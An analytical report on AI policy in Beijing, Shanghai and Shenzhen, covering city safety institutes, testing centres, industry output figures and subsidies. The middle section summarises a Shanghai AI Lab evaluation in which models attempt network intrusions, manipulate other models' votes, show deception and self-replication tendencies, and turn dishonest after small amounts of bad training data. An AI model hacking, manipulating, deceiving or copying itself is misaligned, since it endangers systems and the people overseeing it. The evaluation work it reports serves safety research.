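Shanghai's government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024 and Beijing's did the same in September, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025). No further news of the Shanghai laboratory had appeared by early 2025. It may exist mostly on paper, or its staff may publish under another organisation's name.

Beijing's safety body is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, often called Beijing-AISI. According to Beijing Normal University, the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, and its task is to connect safety research with company self-regulation and government oversight. The same bureau promotes the AI industry and runs the city's compute vouchers.

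The institute's founding dean is Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024), a statement from the month the institute was launched, he called for countries to prepare together for catastrophic or existential risks. He is also the founding director of a second city body, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). "Superalignment" usually means aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The academy's Institute of Automation leads this laboratory with two Beijing universities, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

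Beijing-AISI does not appear to publish its budget or staff numbers, but the author list of its frontier-risk benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough idea of who works there. Twenty of the 21 authors list the institute as an affiliation, and 19 of those also list another organisation. Eighteen of the 21 belong to BrainCog Lab, Zeng's research group at the academy. The city probably gave an existing team a new name and an official role, which costs little at first but adds few new researchers.

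In spring 2026 the institute released a security audit tool for OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents that had prompted warnings from several national agencies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its researchers also did much of the writing for the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the paper recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. It also compares 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The paper presents the writing group's views and does not commit the city.

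### Testing centres

The Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center opened on 1 March 2026 to support Mentougou, a district in western Beijing. It will test data and AI systems, assess risks and help develop standards, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). It should also fill gaps in the district's security governance and support a planned "pilot zone". The announcement does not describe its staff, budget or testing methods, and does not mention frontier AI risks. The other projects shown at the launch were for government services, courts and healthcare, so the centre's first customers may mainly want help with data security.

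Another district body, the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Standardization Research Institute, opened in the city's southeastern development area in August 2024. China Daily (2024) reported that its standards work covers risk prevention and ethics as well as computing power, algorithms and data.

In 2023, Shanghai promised a national-level model testing centre. The city does not appear to have published the centre's budget, staff numbers or any results for named models.

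### The older laboratories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) builds large models and runs FlagEval, a testing platform that includes some safety tests. Elmgren and Guest (2024) judge in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that its biggest contribution to safety is probably bringing experts together. In March 2024, BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on five red lines for AI: copying itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. The city values the academy enough that Mayor Yin Yong spoke at its 2025 conference (Beijing Daily, *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks*, 2025).

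The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more testing. Its OpenCompass platform is widely used, and its SALAD-Bench benchmark covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. It assesses a risk based on where developers deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

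The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. In the green zone, routine deployment and monitoring are enough. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a developer whose model crosses the red line should suspend development or deployment. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to recent models. No model crossed a red line in any of the seven risk areas, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, entered the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

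### What the 2026 evaluation found

Version 1.5 of the laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion between agents. It selects 13 models, eight from Chinese developers and five from American ones, and runs the main hacking and persuasion tests on ten of them.

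For the hacking test, the researchers gave each model standard security tools and 32 isolated practice environments. Seventeen contained a single machine with a known flaw. Seven contained several machines, and in most of these the model had to rule out secure ones. Another five required the model to break into one machine and use it to reach the next. In the last three, an up-to-date firewall protected the target. A model succeeded if it found a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in at least one of five attempts.

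The overall score is a weighted average of the four groups' scores, with weights of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at about 0.335 (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333). The last column of the table comes from a separate persuasion test, in which each model tried to manipulate how another model voted.

| Model | Single machine | Several machines | Chain of machines | Behind a firewall | Overall hacking score | Votes manipulated |
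|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 | 87.5% |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 (ByteDance) | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 | 94.4% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 | 92.7% |
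| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 | 68.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 91.7% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 71.4% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 79.2% |

Most models did much worse once they had to find the vulnerable machine among several. In the hardest chain, Claude and Gemini broke into the first machine, but no model reached the final target.

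The paper has some careless errors. It states that no model got past a firewall, but its results give three models a score of 0.333, which is one success in three. It names Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although Kimi and Grok scored lower. It also describes the scoring as all or nothing, but a score of 0.067 on five tasks must have included partial credit. The conclusion refers to seven models instead of ten, and some of the text may be left over from an earlier version. The ranking of the top two models is probably sound, but the claim about firewalls is not safe to quote.

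In another persuasion test, each model tried to change another model's opinion and succeeded at least 82% of the time, counting any shift in the intended direction. This is weak evidence about how easily people are persuaded, because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. The paper attributes the result to the target models' habit of compliance. Training two Qwen models on examples of how people resist persuasion reduced the average shift by about 60% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one.

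The researchers also tested a defence against hacking in which one AI agent attacks a website and another repairs the flaws it finds. After five rounds, the repairs blocked 90% of attacks without breaking the site. When the agents cooperated instead, up to 60% of the repairs worked only by taking the service down.

Some findings on loss of control are more troubling. Models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when as little as 1–5% of their additional training data was bad. Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

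The February results cover only models available by the end of January 2026. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk scores in its own monitoring had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, so the February results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Can they see, delay or defund a model?

The cyberspace offices have the legal power over releases through the national filing process, and developers must give them access to a chatbot before launching it to the public. Concordia AI counted 302 generative AI systems registered by the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year. The city safety laboratories have no known role in the filing process.

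A laboratory can test a model before release if the developer invites it to. The American safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models, so such an arrangement doesn't need a new law. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does not appear to have a similar agreement with any Chinese developer, and the models in its 2026 evaluation were already available. If the laboratory placed a model in the red zone, the developer would still decide whether to suspend work.

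The bureau that supervises Beijing-AISI could give the institute some power by requiring large applicants for compute vouchers to have their models tested there. The bureau's published voucher conditions for 2026 do not appear to include such a requirement. Officials whose job is to expand the industry may not want to make vouchers harder to get.

The laboratories have more influence through standards. In March 2026, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards set up a dedicated working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Regulators already use the committee's standards to review public chatbots, so every developer could eventually have to pass a test designed in Shanghai. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. But the vice-chairs come from organisations including the national cyber emergency team and a police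 research institute, and may care more about network security.

### Their place in the national association

China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes several months before the launch when groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role. The government backed a coalition instead of choosing between them. The association's Chinese name uses the word for "network" and puts "development" before "safety".

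The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the association's eight founding members. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes three of them as state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The others are universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and think tanks under the industry ministry. Beijing-AISI is not on the list, although Zeng is one of the association's leaders through the academy. The founders include the two cities' older, better-known laboratories but not their safety laboratories from 2024.

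Membership in the association gives the city-backed laboratories a recognised channel to foreign institutes, but no authority over developers. The association mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff or budget, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff.

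### What Shenzhen has

Shenzhen does not appear to have a dedicated AI safety institute, and no Shenzhen organisation is among the association's founders. Its closest equivalent is Peng Cheng Laboratory, which runs the city's large public computer and has helped train advanced Chinese models. Some of its researchers have worked on safety-related topics, such as watermarks that help identify a model. Its director, Gao Wen, has warned of severe AI accidents and co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Elmgren and Guest consider the laboratory a less suitable partner for foreign institutes because of its close links to the Chinese military.

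Unlike Beijing and Shanghai, Shenzhen has a 2022 regulation that requires companies to review their products for risks to public safety, but no specialist body known to check those reviews for frontier AI risks.

### Real capacity, or diplomacy and industry?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the main evidence of real capacity. Before 2025, Chinese evaluators had done little work on risks such as strategic deception. The laboratory now studies many of the same risks as British and American evaluators, with similar methods, and has used testing software from Britain's institute. It also publishes results for named models, including those of leading Chinese companies, whereas CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has usually kept the models in its results anonymous. If Chinese regulators decided to test for frontier AI risks, they could consult the laboratory's experienced evaluators.

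The opposing case is that these bodies mostly help China take part in international discussions and help its companies sell products. Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association largely because it wants a global role. The Beijing institute's director spends much of his time on international work, and in 2025 helped launch a research network on AI governance with Ó hÉigeartaigh, as Beijing Normal University reported. Also in 2025, China's premier announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally to be based in Shanghai, as Elmgren and colleagues reported. The Mentougou testing centre's stated purpose includes safeguarding innovation in the AI industry. In Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026), a senior Shanghai Party official promises to advance innovation and security governance "in parallel", which leaves unclear what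 would happen if the two conflicted.

Diplomatic motives can still lead to useful work, since foreign institutes have little reason to meet a Chinese counterpart that cannot run its own tests. The capacity argument relies too heavily on one laboratory. Elmgren and colleagues would see a larger domestic role for the association as stronger evidence that China's leaders take frontier AI risks seriously. In July 2026 the association held a workshop in Shanghai, where more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants were still discussing what role AI safety institutions should have.

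## Have the programs delivered what they promised?

Beijing set the clearest target of the three cities, a core AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025, and passed it a year early. The industry was worth nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). Wang Nan (2026) reported that the city's development and reform commission estimated about 450 billion yuan for 2025, 50% above the target.

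Beijing's target of at least 10% growth a year was not demanding, since the national industry had just grown by 18%, according to figures Jin gave in 2023. CAICT, the state research institute, estimated that the national industry grew by 40% in 2025 to more than 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Beijing's industry grew by about 29% (450 ÷ 350 ≈ 1.29), which beat the city's target but was slower than the national rate.

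Part of the growth may come from a wider definition of the industry. CAICT valued the national industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022 and just over 900 billion in 2024, after growth of 24% that year, as TechNode (2025) reported. These figures imply a value of about 730 billion for 2023, which would mean the industry grew by 44% that year. ChatGPT created a lot of demand in 2023, but counting more companies as part of the industry could produce the same jump. If Beijing's statisticians also widened their definition, the city's 2023 target and 2025 result measure different things.

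The city had also aimed for more than 1 trillion yuan in related industries by 2025. Neither Wang Nan nor the World Internet Conference (2026), which summarised a city white paper on the industry, gives a result for that target. The AI+ plan's goal of 100 "excellent" industry models and 1,000 successful cases is also hard for outsiders to check, because officials decide what counts as excellent or successful.

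Beijing's January 2026 target is much harder to meet. The core industry must grow by about 49% a year to get from 450 billion to 1 trillion yuan in two years. The city's goal for 2026 is only 550 billion, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*, which is growth of 22% and would leave 82% for 2027. Officials may expect AI agents to bring a boom that year, or the two figures may cover different sets of companies.

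### Shanghai and Shenzhen

Shanghai's 2023 measures list kinds of support but, unlike Beijing's, set no output target. The city's AI industry passed 450 billion yuan at the end of 2024, according to Xinmin Weekly. In early January 2026, the economy commission estimated more than 550 billion for 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025*, 2026). By the spring, Pan Yan, a deputy director of the commission, was giving a figure of more than 637 billion, up 39.5% in a year (Wang Ying, *Shanghai aims to 'unlock' big ideas of AI*, 2026). The later figure is 16% higher than the January estimate.

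In the first nine months of 2025, the output of Shanghai's larger AI companies rose by 39.6% but their profits rose by only 11.4%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *White paper details Shanghai's rise as AI manufacturing hub* (2026). Profit therefore fell from about 11.7% of output to 9.4%. Fierce price competition or heavy spending on research and computing power would explain this.

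Shenzhen's figures are the hardest to follow. The city reported core AI revenue of about 220 billion yuan for 2025, according to Luo Yunpeng. For 2023 there are two very different figures:

- Wang Jingli (2025), in *SZ powers AI ecosystem*, cites a white paper that put the core industry at 38.7 billion yuan, up 12.1%.
- Deng, in the South China Morning Post, reported 80 billion yuan, or 44% of Guangdong province's total.

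Growth from 38.7 billion to 220 billion would be an almost sixfold increase in two years. Yet in its annual work report, *政府工作报告* (2026), the Shenzhen Municipal Government reported only double-digit percentage growth for its AI cluster in 2025. That figure is for value added, which can grow at a different rate from revenue, but a gap this large almost certainly means that officials changed what they counted.

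Shenzhen, which emphasizes applications, published nearly 200 "application scenarios" in 2024 and another 100 in 2025. A scenario is a use that the city advertises so that companies can offer a product for it, such as a robot for a hospital. The totals don't show how many of these products worked or stayed in use.

Shenzhen apparently missed its 2025 target of 25 EFLOPS of AI compute. The work report puts the citywide total at 16.5 EFLOPS, so most of the 54.3 EFLOPS "built and under construction" must still have been under construction. Training vouchers also started slowly. In 2025 the city issued a first batch worth 200 million yuan, two-fifths of what it had set aside each year for developing and training models.

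### What counts as the core AI industry

In 2026, China was still working out how to measure the AI industry. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), a paper for a statistics conference in Malta, describes a method that its authors were trying out at provincial level. The method divides the core industry into computing services, data services, algorithmic models and intelligent terminals (devices such as AI phones). It counts every company in lines of business that belong entirely to AI. In other industries, software and government departments identify the companies that do AI work.

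The second step leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a phone maker sells 10 billion yuan of handsets with a built-in AI assistant. A statistician could count all 10 billion, only the part the assistant plausibly adds, or nothing. Shenzhen makes huge numbers of phones and other devices, so this choice alone could multiply its total. In March 2025 the city set a separate target of over 800 billion yuan for AI terminals by 2026, according to EyeShenzhen's *City reveals strategies to propel AI sector* (2025). That is more than three times the revenue it reported for its entire core AI industry in 2025.

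Revenue totals also count the same work more than once. If a company sells a chip for 10 million yuan, a server maker sells it in a machine for 15 million and a cloud company rents the machine out for 20 million, total revenue is 45 million yuan, although the final customers paid only 20 million. Economic output excludes this double counting, so AI revenue cannot be read as a share of a city's economy.

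Dividing each city's total by its number of companies shows how different the counts are:

| City | Reported total for 2025 | Companies | Average per company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | About 450bn yuan | More than 2,500 | About 180m yuan | Wang Nan |
| Shanghai | More than 637bn yuan | 394 with revenue of at least 20m yuan | About 1.6bn yuan | Wang Ying |
| Shenzhen | About 220bn yuan | More than 2,600 above an official size threshold | About 85m yuan | Luo Yunpeng |

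The average AI company in Shanghai appears to be 19 times as large as the average one in Shenzhen, the home of Huawei and Tencent. Shanghai may be counting all the revenue of a fairly small group of large companies, while Shenzhen counts only the AI part of many companies' revenue.

The three cities' totals add up to about 1.3 trillion yuan. That is more than the figure for all of China, which the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put at just over 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The national figure also includes Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, and everywhere else in the country. Beijing's officials have said that the city has about half of the national industry, but its share is closer to 38% based on the minister's figure.

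Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of progress on large models, the main subject of the 2023 packages, because a city could double its AI industry just by making more devices and servers. In CAICT's breakdown for 2024, models and software frameworks brought in 31.5 billion yuan, about 3.5% of the industry. Infrastructure brought in 309.9 billion and applications 566.5 billion. Much of the growth in applications came from phones, computers and connected cars.

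### Counts of registered models

The number of models that have completed national filing is a more consistent measure because one regulator keeps the register. By the end of February 2026, Beijing had 216, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and Shanghai had 149. Shenzhen reported 49. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The three cities therefore had a little over half of China's filed models.

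Shanghai's count more than doubled, from 60 at the end of 2024 to 137 in the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's total for 2025, a year the city spent handing out vouchers. The national count grew slightly faster, from 302 to 748, so Shanghai's share fell from about 20% to 18%.

The number of filings is a poor guide to quality. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the register, found that Alibaba had 66 registrations and DeepSeek only three. A company can file several versions and products, while a laboratory that concentrates on one excellent model gets a single entry. A city that rewards filings may therefore get more of them without getting better models.

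In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, but they are some months behind the leading American ones. Beijing's white paper is therefore too generous in describing the city's leading commercial models, including Baidu's Ernie, ByteDance's Doubao, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, as level with the best in the world. In an April brokerage report, *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, Zhang and Chen (2026) saw price as the Chinese models' main advantage and noted that developers were willing to sell at close to cost to win customers.

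### DeepSeek and the question of cause

None of these totals shows what would have happened without the city programs. The best-known model developers in Beijing and Shanghai all existed before their city issued its 2023 package. Zhipu started in 2019 and MiniMax in 2021. Moonshot started in the spring of 2023, weeks before Beijing's measures, and StepFun started that same spring, six months before Shanghai's. The programs did not create these companies, though they may have helped them grow or persuaded them to stay.

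DeepSeek developed outside all three cities, in Hangzhou, and came out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), its R1 model put Chinese AI at the global frontier in early 2025. Officials began to watch the company closely after this success. Provincial authorities reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

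| Developer | City | Started | Known backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Beijing | 2019 | State-backed and private investors, later the stock market |
| Moonshot | Beijing | 2023 | Best-known investors are private, including Alibaba |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | 2021 | City-owned fund from late 2023, later the stock market |
| StepFun | Shanghai | 2023 | City-owned funds among its investors |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | 2023 | A hedge fund |

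DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory could reach the frontier without a package from Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen, but not that the subsidies were unnecessary. Few start-ups have a rich hedge fund behind them, as DeepSeek did, and vouchers and city funds are mainly for companies that do not. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, also has industrial policy, as well as universities, Alibaba and state investors, some of which bought into Zhipu. DeepSeek therefore cannot be treated as a company without government help when it is compared with MiniMax.

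DeepSeek also complicates the comparison because it publishes its work. Zhang and Chen describe other Chinese developers building on its open models and focusing on engineering and data to make up for limited compute. Some of the progress in Beijing and Shanghai since 2025 therefore came from freely available research in Hangzhou, which was probably worth more to some companies than a voucher.

The direct subsidies are too small to explain much of the industry's growth. Shanghai's vouchers, at 1 billion yuan a year from 2026, equal about 0.16% of its AI industry's 2025 total. The subsidies are also small compared with what a successful developer can raise. *CES 2026 举办， MiniMax、智谱港股上市* (Jin, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) reports that Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In July, Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion (roughly 27 billion yuan), according to Merits &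 Tree. That is about 90 times the annual compute budget that Zhongguancun's officials proposed for their whole district.

City money could have mattered more when these companies were young. The Shanghai state fund's 2023 investment in MiniMax is one of the better examples of city money possibly making a difference, although the company might have found the money elsewhere. Cities may also have helped in ways that cost little. Beijing's officials now guide each company through the national filing, and they report that this has cut the average time to two months.

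Voucher schemes would be fairly easy to evaluate. Researchers could compare companies just above the minimum spend for Shenzhen's training vouchers, 500,000 yuan a year, with companies just below it, which should otherwise be similar. If the first group later trained more models or hired more engineers, the vouchers would be the likely reason. Simply comparing recipients with rejected applicants would be much less useful, because officials try to choose companies that are already doing well. A proper study would require the city to release data on applicants, including those it turned down.

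### Every region with the same plan

In June 2023, Chinese experts warned against duplicated AI projects in the *Economic Daily* survey by Yang and colleagues. Xi Jinping made the same complaint at a meeting on urban development in July 2025, saying that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) linked the remark to fears of overcapacity, in which too many factories and data centres compete for too few customers.

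The remark is not aimed squarely at the three cities. Only three months earlier Xi had urged Shanghai to take the lead in AI. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have the engineers, customers and investors that most provinces lack, and a country that wanted less duplication would probably concentrate its AI spending there. Their programs still contribute to the problem indirectly, because other places copy them:

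- Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to Singer and Sheehan.
- Wuhan offered up to 20 million yuan for technical breakthroughs and planned to bring AI models into more than 20 industries, according to Global Times' *AI innovation, application high on the agenda of Shenzhen city in 2025*.
- Bao'an, a single district of Shenzhen, has its own target of 55 billion yuan and more than 600 AI companies by 2026, in the Bao'an District Government's action plan.

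Local officials have good reason to keep doing this. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese news, cites analysts who traced the rush of investment to the central government's own calls. Those calls continued in March 2026, when Zheng Shanjie, head of the national planning commission, forecast an AI industry of more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Huanqiu's *上海人工智能产业保持快速增长,企业产业规模突破6300亿元* (2026). The same article quotes a newspaper commentary's warning about saturated industries and losses at listed companies, and its argument that innovation depends more on entrepreneurs than on policy. Ambitious mayors will probably give more weight to Zheng's forecast than to the commentary.

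Governments showed little sign of restraint by the summer of 2026. In July, a year after Xi's question, Beijing issued its measures on AI agents and Wuhan published draft measures on the same subject. Hangzhou and Xiamen released draft regulations to promote their AI industries. That month the Politburo again called for developing the "intelligent economy".

Some duplication is useful. If several cities back different developers, those developers may try different ideas, and one bad choice does less damage. Competition has also helped to make Chinese models cheap. The argument is weaker for data centres, because a second half-empty one mostly adds cost.

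Companies that move for subsidies create a similar waste. When a start-up moves its headquarters to another city, that city's AI total rises and the old city's falls, but the country gains nothing unless the company works better in its new home. In its 2026 work report, Shenzhen promises to regulate how officials attract investment and to tackle "involution" (内卷), exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. The city will also improve a system of "first talks, first report". As the name suggests, officials are to report their first negotiations with a company, which should make it harder for the company to play one district off against another but won't stop bidding between Shenzhen and Shanghai.

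### Small grants and strained budgets

The cities spread much of their money across many companies. Shenzhen plans to give research subsidies to more than 2,000 small and medium-sized companies in 2026. A 1 million yuan voucher from Shanghai is useful to a team adapting an existing model for hospitals, but it would cover very little of the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

Officials can reasonably reply that they do not know which start-ups will succeed. In an article from Fudan University, an official in Xuhui, where Mosu Space is based, defends tolerating failure. Small grants limit the loss on each company, and the strongest developers can raise far more from investors. This approach makes sense for applications, but it is less convincing as a way to produce the fundamental breakthroughs that the 2023 packages also promised.

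Many Chinese local governments can hardly afford an AI program. Singer and Sheehan describe debt crises after 2022 that left some unable to pay salaries. They also found that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to early 2025, while state-owned companies and indebted local governments pressed ahead with AI projects. Private money has since returned, at least to Beijing, where AI companies raised 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government.

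Budgets are less of a constraint in Shenzhen. Its general public revenue rose by 6.4% in 2025 to 416 billion yuan, and the 500 million yuan a year for model development and training is about 0.12% of that revenue. The city also issued a record 106 billion yuan of new bonds that year, and its leaders still tell departments to "live frugally", but AI vouchers put little strain on the budget. Data centres and investment funds cost far more and are harder to cancel.

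A poor city that copies every part of these programs takes a much bigger risk. Singer and Sheehan argue that it would make no economic sense for every province to train its own frontier model, and that free models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen are a cheaper option. A province could adapt one of these for its steelworks or hospitals.
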